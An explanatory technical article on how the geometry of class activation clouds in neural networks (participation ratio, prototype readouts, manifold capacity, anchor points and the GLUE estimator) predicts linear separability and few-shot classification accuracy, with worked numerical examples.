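# Population-geometry measures that predict classification and few-shot accuracy in neural networks

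## What are these measures, and what are they meant to predict?

Population-geometry measures are numbers that describe how a neural network arranges its responses to many inputs. When a network processes a thousand photographs of dogs, each photograph produces a pattern of values in the network's internal units. Each pattern is a point in a space with one axis per unit, so the dog photographs form a cloud of points, and photographs of cats form another. Several theories, mostly from statistical physics and computational neuroscience, relate the size, shape and position of these clouds to how well a simple classifier can tell the classes apart or learn a new class from a few examples.

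The idea comes from research on primate vision. DiCarlo and Cox (2007), in *Untangling invariant object recognition*, asked why recognising an object is hard. The eye sends signals to the brain through about a million retinal ganglion cells, so the response to one glimpse of a face is a point in a space with about a million dimensions. As the face turns or the light changes, the point moves over a curved surface, called the object's "manifold". At the retina, the manifolds of two different faces are like crumpled sheets of paper pressed together. They never cross, so the information that distinguishes the faces is present, but no flat boundary separates them. DiCarlo and Cox proposed that later stages of the visual system untangle the manifolds. Their evidence was that simple linear classifiers could read an object's category from about 200 neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage,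 but failed on a simulated population of the same size from V1, an early stage. More powerful classifiers did not do substantially better on the inferotemporal neurons, which suggests that the format of the representation mattered more than the strength of the classifier.

Artificial networks pose the same problem in a more convenient form, since a researcher can record every unit for any input.

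### Clouds, centroids and spread

A layer's activations are the values its units take for one input. Listed in order, they form a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension per unit. In ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, the last layer before the output has 2,048 units, so it represents each picture as a point in 2,048 dimensions.

A class manifold is the cloud of activation vectors that a layer produces for the examples of one class. In mathematics, a manifold locally resembles Euclidean space. *Neural population geometry* (Chung and Abbott, 2021) points out that recorded clouds often don't, because of noise and sparse sampling, but nothing below assumes that they do.

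The same scheme applies to language models once the classes are defined. In *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026) used a collection of short stories and grouped places in the text into one class if the next word was a form of the same word, such as "say", "says" and "said". For models that generate text from left to right, each point in a class is the activation just before that word.

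The centroid of a class is the mean of its activation vectors, and the plain radius is the root-mean-square distance of those vectors from the centroid. This number means little by itself, because doubling every activation in the network doubles the radius without making any two classes easier or harder to separate. Each theory therefore uses a relative radius. Avidan and colleagues divide the radius by the distance of the centroid from the origin. The theory of manifold capacity, as Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024) summarise it in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, measures spread relative to the distance between class centroids. Radii from papers that use different normalisations are therefore not comparable.

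Two clouds of equal radius can still have very different shapes. The covariance matrix of a cloud records how its coordinates vary together, and its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along the cloud's own perpendicular axes. Their sum is the squared plain radius. The participation ratio condenses them into a count of the directions in which the cloud varies appreciably:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

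For a cloud with eigenvalues 4, 1 and 1, the square of the sum is 6² = 36 and the sum of the squares is 16 + 1 + 1 = 18, so the ratio is 36/18 = 2. The cloud extends in three directions, but one of them dominates, so it counts as two-dimensional. Eigenvalues of 2, 2 and 2 would give a ratio of 3, and eigenvalues of 6, 0 and 0 would give 1, although all three clouds have the same radius, √6. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025) explains that the ratio ranges from 1, when a single direction carries all the variance, to the full number of dimensions, when all carry equal shares.

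The participation ratio is used instead of a count of the nonzero eigenvalues because, as *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) explains, that count rises by one whenever a negligible eigenvalue appears. In the example, adding a fourth eigenvalue of 0.01 raises the count from three to four but the participation ratio only from 2 to about 2.007.

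Small samples bias the ratio downwards. For large, evenly scaled data, Chun and colleagues derive an approximate rule in which the reciprocal of the measured ratio equals the reciprocal of the true ratio, plus one over the number of examples, plus one over the number of recorded units. A cloud whose true ratio is 50, sampled with 100 examples in 1,000 units, would have a measured ratio of about 32. Comparing a class of 50 photographs with a class of 1,000 is risky without a correction, which Chun and colleagues provide.

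### Reading the class from an activation

A linear readout computes a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant for each class, and picks the class with the largest result. In symbols, y = Wz + b, where z is the activation vector, W holds the weights and b holds the constants. The boundary between any two classes is flat (a hyperplane). A linear probe is a linear readout trained on a frozen network. Training changes W and b but not the network's own weights, as *How to Probe* (2025) notes, so the probe can only recombine what the network already provides. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) applied probes to successive layers and found that linear separability rose steadily with depth.

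The prototype classifier dispenses with training. In the version of Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, one averages the activation vectors of the labelled examples of each class and assigns a new input to the class with the nearest average. This looks like a different kind of rule, but it is a linear readout too. For an activation z and a centroid c, the negative squared distance expands to

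−‖z − c‖² = −‖z‖² + 2c·z − ‖c‖²

The term ‖z‖² is the same for every class, so it cancels when classes are compared. This leaves a weighted sum with weights 2c and constant −‖c‖².

Avidan and colleagues instead rescale each centroid to length one and choose the class whose centroid then has the largest dot product with the activation. This projection rule can disagree with the nearest-centroid rule. For example, if the centroids are at (4, 0) and (0, 2), an activation at (2, 1.5) is nearer to the second (2.06 against 2.5) but has a larger projection on the first (2 against 1.5).

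The prototype classifier is useful for theory because its weights are properties of the clouds, so the clouds' geometry determines its accuracy. It is also relevant to the readouts people train, since Avidan and colleagues found that its accuracy closely follows that of trained linear readouts. *A Closer Look at Prototype Classifier for Few-shot Image Classification* (2021) stresses its practical advantages: it works with any trained feature extractor and has fewer settings to tune than a trained probe.

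Averages can be computed from few examples, so they suit m-shot learning, which means learning a class from m labelled examples, here with the network frozen. In *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022) used a ResNet50 trained on 1,000 categories of images and tested it on 1,000 new categories, such as the coati and the numbat. For each pair of new categories, they averaged the network's activations for a few pictures of each, then assigned further pictures to the category with the nearer average. Accuracy was 98.6 percent with five pictures per category and 92.0 percent with one. A ResNet50 with random weights reached 56 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

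Those figures are for choices between two classes, and an accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing the number of classes. Snell and colleagues used five classes and a much smaller network, and reported 49.4 percent accuracy from one example and 68.2 percent from five on *mini*ImageNet, a standard set of small photographs.

### Why predict an accuracy that one can measure?

Anyone who has the labelled examples needed to compute a centroid and a covariance matrix can also run the classifier on them directly, so geometry is useful primarily for explaining the classifier's accuracy. Chung and Abbott observe that large clouds with few dimensions and small clouds with many can be equally separable, so two layers may have the same score for different reasons.

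St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2025), in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, found that some regions of the human visual cortex support better few-shot classification than others because of differences in the distance between class centres. In the early and middle layers of artificial networks, the gain came from clouds spreading over more dimensions. Accuracy curves alone would have shown a rise in both cases without revealing the different causes. The same decomposition lets researchers compare models, or successive layers, by what has changed in the clouds.

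Forecasting is harder, because the accuracy is not yet available. A developer choosing between two pretrained networks may not know which classes the network will later have to distinguish. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers that had almost identical accuracy on their training classes but differed markedly in how well a linear probe could separate new classes. Geometric measurements on the training classes tracked that difference far better than accuracy on those classes did.

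### Four targets

"Predicting accuracy" can mean four things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the next.

The accuracy of a model or a layer is a single number, averaged over classes. Most comparisons between networks concern this average.

A network's accuracy on a single class can be far from its mean accuracy over all classes. Avidan and colleagues measured a mean of 85.5 percent for the vision model DINOv3 over the thousand classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but only 61.8 percent on one of those classes. A measure could therefore rank networks perfectly by mean accuracy without identifying the classes on which each network does poorly.

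Another target is the accuracy of a model's own answers when prompted. This can differ from probe accuracy because a probe is a readout added by the researcher, while the model answers using its own later layers and output layer, which may use the information differently. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, warn that high probe accuracy shows only that information is decodable, not that later computation uses it. A layer could thus separate true statements from false ones almost perfectly in a model that answers true-or-false questions at chance.

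To test whether a model uses the information a probe detects, researchers can delete the probe's direction from the activations and check whether the model's answers change. A change is evidence that the model relied on the information, but no change is inconclusive because the model may also hold the information elsewhere.

The last target is the model's answer on a single trial, meaning one input and the model's response to it. Statistics of a cloud can't show which of these answers will be wrong, because they are the same for every input in the cloud. Suppose a model answers 92 percent of the questions of some type correctly. A forecaster who knows only this should predict "correct" every time, and will be right on 92 percent of trials but miss every error. Doing better requires a measurement on the individual point, such as where the input's activation lies between two centroids.

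### Derivation, bound and correlation

The predictions also differ in how they are justified. A prototype classifier can assign each input to the class with the nearer centroid. If it uses the exact centroids of two classes a distance d apart, its boundary lies halfway between them. It then misclassifies an input from the first class only when that input is displaced from its own centroid by more than d/2 towards the other. If d is four times σ, the standard deviation of the first class along the line between the centroids, an error requires a displacement of more than 2σ.

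If the cloud is Gaussian along that line, the error rate is 2.3 percent. This is a derived prediction, meaning that it comes from a formula with measured inputs and is not adjusted to fit the observed accuracy. The few-shot signal-to-noise ratio of Sorscher and colleagues, which gives the error of a prototype classifier built from m examples, is also used to make derived predictions. Such predictions are precise, but they can be wrong when their assumptions fail. Avidan and colleagues found that real clouds have heavier tails than a Gaussian and had to correct the radius in their formula.

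Chebyshev's inequality bounds the error rate without assuming any shape for the cloud. At most a quarter of any distribution lies two or more standard deviations from its mean, so the error rate is at most 25 percent. This bound holds for every cloud with these measurements, but it can be too loose to be of much practical use. For the Gaussian cloud, the true error is only 2.3 percent.

Finding a correlation requires no theory of the error. Researchers measure geometry and accuracy in many networks and check whether the two vary together. The correlation shows whether accuracy tends to rise or fall as a geometric measure changes, but it seldom gives an error rate. It may also fail to hold for networks unlike those in the sample, so the natural check is to test it on new ones. Chou and colleagues did this with publicly released networks, after first studying networks they had trained themselves.

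A single measure can have more than one of these roles. Effective dimension, one of the quantities Chou and colleagues used, appears in a derived formula for manifold capacity, which is the largest number of class manifolds per activation dimension that a hyperplane can still separate. Effective dimension is also correlated with accuracy on classes the network has never seen, but the formula does not give that accuracy.

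## How does manifold capacity turn the shape of class clouds into a number?

Manifold capacity builds on an older result about single points. If P points in N dimensions are split into two groups by coin toss, a hyperplane can almost certainly separate the groups if P is below about 2N. Replacing each point with a cloud lowers this limit, and manifold capacity theory gives the new limit in terms of the clouds' size and dimension.

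### Two points per dimension

P points have 2^P possible labellings with +1 and −1. In 1965 Thomas Cover counted how many of these a hyperplane through the origin can separate. The points must be in general position, meaning that any N of them are linearly independent. Chung (2017), in *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds*, a doctoral thesis, gives the count as

2 × [C(P−1, 0) + C(P−1, 1) + … + C(P−1, N−1)]

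where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Four points in a plane give 2 × (1 + 3) = 8, which is half of the 16 labellings.

Dividing the count by 2^P gives the probability that P − 1 tosses of a fair coin produce at most N − 1 heads. In 100 dimensions, a hyperplane can therefore separate more than 99.99 percent of the labellings of 150 points, exactly half for 200 points, and fewer than 0.1 percent for 250. The drop gets sharper as N grows, because the share of heads tends to be closer to one half when there are more tosses. In the limit, the capacity is exactly two points per dimension.

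The physicist Elizabeth Gardner later reached the same limit by a method that also works for clouds. Consider all the hyperplanes that classify every point correctly. Each added point rules out some of them, and at capacity only one is left. Gardner could also require a margin κ, so that every point lies at least a distance κ from the hyperplane. The unit of distance is the typical size of a point's projection on a random direction. The capacity of points at margin κ, written α₀(κ), satisfies

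1/α₀(κ) = ∫ (t + κ)² φ(t) dt, from t = −κ to infinity

where φ is the standard normal density. At κ = 0 the integral is half the variance of a standard normal variable, so the capacity is 2. At κ = 1 the capacity is about 0.52, and for large margins it is close to 1/κ².

### From points to balls

Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2015), in *Linear Readout of Object Manifolds*, applied Gardner's method to simple shapes. Each shape gets one random label, and the hyperplane must leave the whole shape on the correct side. The simplest case is a line segment. If R is half the segment's length divided by the distance of its midpoint from the origin, the capacity α at zero margin satisfies

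1/α = 1/2 + (2/π) arctan R

Very short segments have a capacity of 2, the same as points. At R = 1, the two ends of a randomly oriented segment are uncorrelated, so P segments are as hard to separate as 2P points, and the capacity is 1. For infinitely long segments, the capacity is 2/3. A hyperplane can avoid cutting an infinite line only if it is parallel to the line. Making it parallel to P lines uses up P of the N dimensions, and the midpoints can be separated in the remaining N − P dimensions only if P is less than 2(N − P), which means P/N is less than 2/3.

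The same argument covers clouds that extend without limit in D directions. The separating hyperplane must run parallel to all P clouds, which uses up PD dimensions and leaves a capacity of 2/(1 + 2D), or about 0.095 for D = 10. This is the worst case, because a D-dimensional cloud never uses up more than D dimensions, even if it contains infinitely many points. The number of separable clouds therefore grows in proportion to N, so it makes sense to count clouds per dimension.

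Balls of limited radius fall between these extremes. In Gardner's units, the centroid's projection on the hyperplane's normal has a typical size of 1, and the projection of each of the ball's D axes has a typical size of R. When D is large, the axes together make the ball extend about R√D from its centroid towards the hyperplane. The centroid must be at least that far from the hyperplane for the whole ball to be on the correct side. Separating small balls with margin κ is therefore equivalent to separating points with margin κ + R√D.

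Even a small cloud can therefore be hard to separate if it extends in many dimensions. For a ball whose radius is a tenth of its centroid's distance from the origin and which extends in 400 dimensions, R√D is 2 and the capacity is about 0.2, compared with 2 for points.

### Anchor points

The class clouds of a real network are neither segments nor balls. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017), in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, extended the theory to clouds of any shape by working out which points fix the position of the hyperplane. Among the hyperplanes that separate the clouds, take the one with the largest margin. Its normal vector w is a weighted sum of one point from each cloud:

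w = λ₁y₁x₁ + λ₂y₂x₂ + … + λ_P y_P x_P

Here y is a cloud's label, λ is a nonnegative weight, and x is the cloud's anchor point. Replacing every cloud with its anchor point would not change the best hyperplane. Anchor points thus generalise support vectors, the data points that determine the boundary of a support vector machine. Clouds well away from the hyperplane have λ = 0 and do not affect it.

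An anchor point can lie anywhere in the cloud's convex hull, the region inside a skin stretched tightly around the cloud, so it need not be an activation the network has produced. If the edge of the margin touches the cloud at a single point, that point is the anchor. If the edge lies flush against a flat face of the cloud, the anchor is somewhere inside that face.

The anchor point also depends on the other clouds and their labels. *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (Cohen, Chung and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a class of vases, which has a different anchor point against a class of cabbages than against a class of birdhouses. Randomly varying the labels and positions of the other clouds therefore produces a distribution of anchor points for each cloud. The theory computes the cloud's radius and dimension from this distribution.

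Let s be the displacement of the anchor point from the centroid, in units of the centroid's distance from the origin. Let t be a vector of independent standard normal numbers, one for each direction in which the cloud extends. It stands for the combined influence of all the other clouds on the hyperplane. The effective radius R and effective dimension D are then

R² = average of ‖s‖²

D = average of (t · s/‖s‖)²

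For a small ball, s always points directly away from t, so D is the average of ‖t‖², which equals the ball's number of dimensions. For a needle-shaped cloud, the anchor points are always at the two ends. The projection of t onto the needle's axis has a mean square of 1, so D = 1. D therefore measures how many directions the anchor points spread over.

Li and colleagues instead divide by the distance between centroids, which makes R smaller by a factor of √2 when the centroids are placed randomly at equal distances from the origin.

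For small ellipsoids, the effective dimension D equals the participation ratio computed from the squared axis lengths. Unlike the participation ratio, D also depends on how large the cloud is relative to its distance from the origin. Chung and colleagues worked through an ellipsoid with ten long axes and 190 axes a tenth as long. D was about 14 while the long radii were below about 0.3 of the centroid's distance from the origin, and it rose towards 200 as they enlarged the ellipsoid without changing its shape. D rises because an axis of relative radius r contributes to the anchor points in proportion to r²/(1 + r²), which levels off once r exceeds 1, so the long axes stop dominating the short ones.

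### A formula with two inputs

When D is about five or more, Chung and colleagues found that R and D are enough to determine the capacity approximately, whatever the cloud's shape:

α ≈ α₀( (κ + R√D) / √(1 + R²) )

R√D is the same extra margin as for balls. The denominator is the length of a typical anchor point, measured from the origin, and rescales the margin to match. If R√D is well above 1 and κ is zero, the large-margin rule α₀(x) ≈ 1/x² applies and the formula reduces to

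α ≈ (1 + 1/R²) / D

With D = 10, the capacity is 0.2 at R = 1 and 0.5 at R = 0.5. In a layer with 1,000 units, a hyperplane could therefore separate random groupings of about 200 classes at R = 1 and 500 at R = 0.5. For very large clouds, the capacity approaches 1/D, so further growth barely lowers it.

The short formula is easy to misuse. The table compares it with the exact integral for ten-dimensional balls from Chung and colleagues' 2015 paper.

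| R | R√D | Short formula | Exact capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.16 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.58 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 10.1 | 1.26 |

The last estimate is impossible, since no cloud can have a higher capacity than a point. The formula fails once R√D falls below about 1, because 1/x² no longer approximates α₀(x) well there, and it is already quite inaccurate at R√D = 1.58. The version with α₀ still works and gives 1.24 for the smallest balls. Clouds this small extend very little compared with the typical distance of a centroid from the hyperplane. A hyperplane that separates the centroids with a small margin also separates the clouds, so the capacity approaches 2.

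Reducing the clouds to two numbers works on real activations. Cohen and colleagues replaced the clouds in AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, with balls of the same R and D, and the capacity in each layer stayed close to that of the original clouds.

Cohen and colleagues note that if each recorded cloud has M points, the capacity is at least 2/M, the value for points grouped at random. For 50 photographs per class, the minimum is 0.04. Because this minimum depends on M, capacities measured with different numbers of examples are not directly comparable.

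Capacity can also be understood as "packability". *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) describes it in terms of the smallest random subspace in which the clouds can still be separated, which is also one way to estimate it from data. Separating fifty classes takes about 250 dimensions if their capacity is 0.2 and about 100 if it is 0.5.

### When clouds are correlated

The formulas so far assume that the clouds have unrelated positions and orientations. In a real network, similar classes often have neighbouring centroids, and a change in lighting may move the activations of many classes in the same direction. Wakhloo, Sussman and Chung (2022), in *Linear Classification of Neural Manifolds with Correlated Variability*, derived the capacity for arbitrary correlations and solved it explicitly for spheres. In their model, every pair of centroids has the same correlation ψ,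 and the corresponding axes of any two spheres have correlation λ. At zero margin, the only effect is to change the relative radius:

corrected R = R × √(1 − λ) / √(1 − ψ)

Correlated centroids lower the capacity, because the part of each centroid that all classes share cannot help tell them apart. At a correlation of ψ = 0.75, the remaining part is half as long as the full centroid, which doubles the relative radius. For clouds with D = 10 and R = 0.5, this lowers the capacity given by the short formula from 0.5 to 0.2. With fully correlated centroids the capacity is 0, because clouds around the same centroid cannot lie on opposite sides of a hyperplane.

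Manifold capacity is higher when the clouds' axes are correlated. If all clouds stretch in the same D directions, a hyperplane parallel to those directions avoids cutting any cloud, and this uses up D dimensions in total instead of D per cloud. A correlation of λ = 0.75 halves the relative radius, and fully correlated axes make the clouds as easy to separate as points.

The effect of correlations on capacity varies between networks. Cohen and colleagues used a simpler correction: they removed the strongest shared directions from the centroids, then applied the theory for uncorrelated manifolds. In their networks, correlations between axes had little effect on capacity. Wakhloo and colleagues tried the same correction on a ResNet50 trained with SimCLR, a method that learns from unlabelled images by matching altered copies of the same picture. The correction substantially overestimated capacity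 in the later layers, whereas their own formula agreed with direct simulation.

### Curved boundaries and continuous labels

In the early layers of image classifiers, linear capacity stays near its lower bound. These layers may do little to organise the classes, or they may organise them in a way that a flat boundary cannot use. Mignacco, Chou and Chung (2024) developed a capacity theory for a more flexible readout in *Nonlinear classification of neural manifolds with contextual information*. In this readout, K fixed hyperplanes divide the activation space into 2^K regions, called contexts. Each region has its own linear classifier, so the overall boundary is made of flat pieces. If a cloud extends across several regions, each region's classifier must handle the part that falls there.

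For random points, K cuts give a capacity of at most 2 × 2^K, or two points per dimension for each region. Three cuts make eight regions and raise the maximum from 2 to 16. To reach this maximum, the cuts must be at right angles so that every region gets an equal share of the points. Otherwise the most crowded region reaches its limit first. But each region has its own N weights, so the readout still separates only two random points per trained weight.

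Mignacco and colleagues measured capacity on ResNet-50 activations, using 50 classes of 50 images each. Linear capacity was fairly flat until the last layers, but two regions were enough to detect reorganisation much earlier. In the version trained with labels, the final layer reached a capacity of 0.1 with a single linear classifier, while the first hidden layer needed 16 regions to reach the same capacity. The number of regions needed for a given capacity is therefore a rough measure of how complicated the boundary between classes must be. It also depends on where the cuts are made. Cuts based on the principal components of the activations, the directions in which they vary most, gave higher capacities than random cuts in every case.

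Slatton, Chou and Chung (2026), in *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables*, extended capacity to continuous labels, such as an object's size or position. The readout must produce the right value, within a set tolerance, for every point in a cloud. With zero tolerance, the capacity for single points is 1, compared with 2 for two-way classification, because an exact value imposes an equation on the weights, while a two-way label imposes only an inequality. As in classification, larger radii and dimensions reduce capacity. Correlations between centroids and between axes rescale the radius by the same factor that Wakhloo, Sussman and Chung found.

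### Margin and accuracy on new examples

Capacity depends on whether, for each random labelling, some hyperplane puts every point of every cloud on the correct side. It is not a prediction of accuracy on held-out examples. A classifier trained on a sample of dog photographs must also classify photographs outside the sample, and its error rate depends on how often they fall in each part of the cloud. As Chung points out, separability does not depend on these frequencies, so one odd photograph constrains the hyperplane as much as a thousand identical ones would.

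Li and colleagues therefore use the margin as a stand-in for test accuracy. Below capacity, many hyperplanes separate the clouds, and the margin is the distance that the best of them keeps from the nearest anchor points. If it is wide, a new example can fall somewhat outside the sampled cloud and still be on the correct side. Solving the capacity formula for κ, again with the large-margin rule, gives

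κ = √((1 + R²)/α) − R√D

where α is now the actual number of classes per dimension. Take 200 classes in 1,000 units, so that α = 0.2, and let D = 10. At R = 1 the margin is zero, because the layer is exactly at capacity. At R = 0.5 it is about 0.92. When Li and colleagues held α fixed in ResNets, at a value close to the lowest capacity of any layer, the margin grew about sevenfold from the pixels to the last layer before the output.

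Their case for the margin rests on an analogy with support vector machines, where wide margins tend to go with good generalisation. The formula itself gives no error rate. Chung went a step further with an approximate calculation for high-dimensional clouds. Suppose a classifier trains on m examples from each cloud. Its hyperplane must lie beyond the most extreme of these examples, whose distance from the centroid grows like √(2 ln m) if the cloud is roughly Gaussian along the hyperplane's normal. If a margin of κ separates the full clouds, the error on new examples then falls in proportion to

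exp(−κ√(2 ln m)) / m

With κ = 1, going from 10 to 100 examples per class would cut the error by a factor of about 24, compared with 10 under the usual 1/m rule. If no hyperplane separates the full clouds, the error approaches a nonzero limit as m grows, and the excess over that limit shrinks as 1/m. Simulations with ellipsoids in 50 dimensions agreed with both results.

The average over random labellings can also be a poor guide to a particular task. If the animal classes cluster in one part of the space and the vehicle classes in another, their centroids are correlated and the capacity is low, even though animals are easy to separate from vehicles. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that such clustering may help with specific classifications. High dimension also reduces capacity, but according to Li and colleagues it helps a prototype classifier learn a new class from a few examples.

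## How is capacity computed from a real network, and what has it tracked?

*Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency Reveals Structure and Computation in Neural Populations* (Chou, Kim and colleagues, 2024) introduced GLUE, a method that computes capacity and its geometric components directly from recorded activations. Unlike earlier formulas, GLUE doesn't assume random labels or Gaussian correlations between clouds.

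### From activations to a capacity

The most direct way to measure capacity is by simulation. One projects the activations onto a random subspace of n dimensions, labels each class +1 or −1, and tests whether a hyperplane through the origin separates the two groups. Repeating this many times gives the fraction of cases that are separable. The critical dimension, N_crit, is the smallest n at which this fraction reaches one half, and the capacity is P/N_crit, where P is the number of classes. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) notes that this search is slow and that its result depends somewhat on the settings.

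GLUE replaces the search with an average:

1. Record one layer's activations for M examples of each class.
2. Give each class a label and multiply its activations by that label. A hyperplane through the origin separates the two groups exactly when all these signed points lie on one side of it.
3. Form the cone of the signed points, which contains every sum of signed points with nonnegative weights.
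4. Draw a vector t of independent standard normal numbers, one per unit, and find the point of the cone nearest to t. This is the projection of t onto the cone.
5. Square the length of the projection. Repeat with new labels and new vectors, and take the mean.

The result is the critical dimension:

N_crit = average of ‖projection of t onto the cone‖²

In step 2, the analyst can assign labels at random, separate each class in turn from all the others, or use the one grouping that matters for a task. Step 4 is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves.

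The average gives the expected results in simple cases. The cone of a single point is a ray. Half of the time, t points away from the ray and its projection is zero. Otherwise, the projection's squared length has a mean of 1, so the overall average is 1/2. If P points lie at right angles to one another, their contributions add up to P/2, which gives the familiar capacity of two points per dimension.

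A planar wedge with an angle of θ degrees contributes 1/2 + θ/180. Seen from the origin, a line segment of relative half-length R spans an angle of 2 arctan R, so it contributes 1/2 + (2/π) arctan R, which matches the formula for segments. A cloud that extends without limit in D directions contributes D + 1/2, which gives the worst-case capacity of 2/(1 + 2D).

A wider cone gives a larger critical dimension because fewer hyperplanes have all of it on one side. After a projection to n dimensions, the readout can use only hyperplanes whose normals lie in a random n-dimensional subspace. The rarer the suitable normals, the larger n must be before the subspace is likely to contain one. If the signed points surround the origin, the cone fills the whole space and no hyperplane works. The projection of t onto the cone is then t itself, and the average equals N, the number of units.

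Chou and colleagues compared the formula with simulation on several sets of neural recordings and found almost perfect agreement, whereas earlier theories were often quite inaccurate. In recordings from mice, the predicted and measured numbers of neurons needed to separate two classes had a correlation of 0.99. Chou and colleagues posted the GLUE paper as a preprint in 2024, revised it in March 2025, and list it as under review.

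### Average case and best case

A support vector machine (SVM) also searches for a separating hyperplane, but it can use all N units and picks the hyperplane with the widest margin. It can therefore use a difference that exists along a single direction, whereas capacity is high only if the difference remains after most random projections.

Suppose two classes in a layer of 1,000 units have different centroids and vary equally in every direction. A random projection to 100 dimensions typically shrinks the distance between the centroids to √(100/1,000), or about 32 percent, of its original value. The spread along each remaining direction stays the same, so the classes overlap more. This loss doesn't occur when an SVM is trained on all 1,000 units.

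In their 2026 study of image classifiers, Chou and colleagues call the SVM a best-case measure for this reason. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* calls the SVM's margin a worst-case measure. Both descriptions are right, because the SVM uses the best hyperplane and the margin is the distance from that hyperplane to the nearest point.

*Representational learning by optimization of neural manifolds in an olfactory memory network* applied GLUE to a brain circuit. It describes capacity as a measure of how suitable the clouds are for learning a classification, rather than how well an optimal decoder with access to all neurons performs. A network's output layer has access to all units of the layer before it, so the network can still be accurate when capacity in that earlier layer is low.

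### Dimension, radius and utility

The projection of t is a weighted sum of signed activations. For each class, the weighted average of the activations is the class's anchor point for that draw. The average of a class's anchor points over all draws is its anchor centre, and an anchor point's displacement from this centre is its axis part.

From these, GLUE computes three averages. A is the average squared length of the projection of t onto the anchor points, which equals N_crit. B is the same quantity for the axis parts alone, as if every cloud were centred on the origin. C is a reduced version of B that takes the centres into account. For a single cloud whose axis part has length r relative to its centre and is perpendicular to it, C is B × r²/(1 + r²), so C is much smaller than B when the cloud is small. The effective measures are

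D = B/P

R² = C/(B − C)

utility = C/A

In the single-cloud case, C/(B − C) is r², so R is the cloud's relative radius. Multiplying the three measures together in the right way cancels B and C:

utility × (1 + 1/R²)/D = (C/A) × (B/C) × (P/B) = P/A

Since P/A is the capacity, this gives

N_crit = P × D / (utility × (1 + 1/R²))

For two classes with D = 10, R = 1 and a utility of 0.9, the critical dimension is 20/(0.9 × 2), or about 11.1, and the capacity is 2/11.1, or about 0.18. This dimension and utility are within the ranges that Chou and colleagues measured in a set of publicly released ImageNet classifiers, which were about 6 to 13 for effective dimension and 0.89 to 0.96 for utility.

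Without the utility, the formula reduces to the approximation α ≈ (1 + 1/R²)/D, so utility is the ratio of the true capacity to the capacity computed from radius and dimension alone. For uncorrelated balls, D and R are the balls' own dimension and radius. The ten-dimensional balls from the previous section then have a utility of about 0.9 at R = 1, 0.72 at R = 0.5 and 0.12 at R = 0.1. Shrinking them from R = 0.5 to R = 0.1 multiplies the approximation by 20 but the true capacity by only 3.5, because capacity cannot exceed that of points.

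As Chou and colleagues describe it, low utility indicates that a network has compressed its classes beyond the point where compression helps separate them. They note that utility approaches zero as clouds collapse to points. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they associate high utility with compact clouds, which is hard to reconcile with that limit.

### What can distort the value

Adding examples can only widen the cone, so it can only lower the measured capacity. Chou and colleagues used 50 points per class throughout. *Sensory cortex plasticity supports auditory social learning* applied the older capacity theory to recordings from the auditory system. To compare two sounds, it drew equal numbers of trials for each and averaged the capacity over 30 random subsamples.

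The number of random vectors matters less, because using few of them adds noise but no bias. With N_crit near 11 and fixed labels, the squared length has a standard deviation of roughly 5 to 7 across draws, so 200 draws are enough to estimate N_crit to within about 3 or 4 percent.

The choice of classes and labels has larger effects. Chou and colleagues (2026) analysed the classes in pairs, which takes less computation than analysing them all together but can miss some groupings that a hyperplane cannot separate. If three small clouds lie along a straight line, a hyperplane can separate any two of them, but none can separate the middle one from the outer two. Capacity values computed from pairs are therefore not interchangeable with those computed from whole sets of classes.

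Capacity also depends on where the origin is, because the hyperplane must pass through it. Many image classifiers have units whose activations are never negative, so two activations from classes with opposite labels may point in nearly the same direction. Their signed versions then point in nearly opposite directions and span a wedge of almost 180 degrees, which makes N_crit about 1.5 and the capacity about 1.3. If the mean of the two activations is subtracted first, the signed versions point in the same direction, N_crit is 0.5 and the capacity is 4.

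Centring has tripled the capacity without moving the points apart. With random labels the effect is smaller. Averaged over equal and opposite labels, N_crit is 1 before centring and 0.75 afterwards, which raises the capacity from 2 to about 2.7. (The usual maximum of 2 does not apply to the centred pair, because the two points lie on one line through the origin and so are not in general position.)

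Comparing layers also involves choices about preprocessing. In convolutional networks, which apply the same filters at every position in an image, Chou and colleagues averaged each filter's responses over all positions, which discards information about where a feature appeared. They also applied a step called Gaussianization to ensure that the classes were separable before any projection. Separability matters because the formula returns N when the signed points surround the origin, and the capacity, P/N, then reflects only how many units the researcher recorded.

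Correlations between classes change the effective radius and dimension even when each class's cloud keeps its size and shape. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* tested this on pairs of artificial Gaussian clouds. When the clouds were uncorrelated, the effective radius and dimension followed the true values. Making the centres more alike lowered capacity and, at high correlations, increased the effective radius. Aligning the clouds' axes raised capacity and, at high correlations, reduced the effective dimension.

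In the formula of Wakhloo, Sussman and Chung, by contrast, aligned axes reduce the corrected radius but do not change the dimension. "The dimension fell" can therefore mean different things under the two theories.

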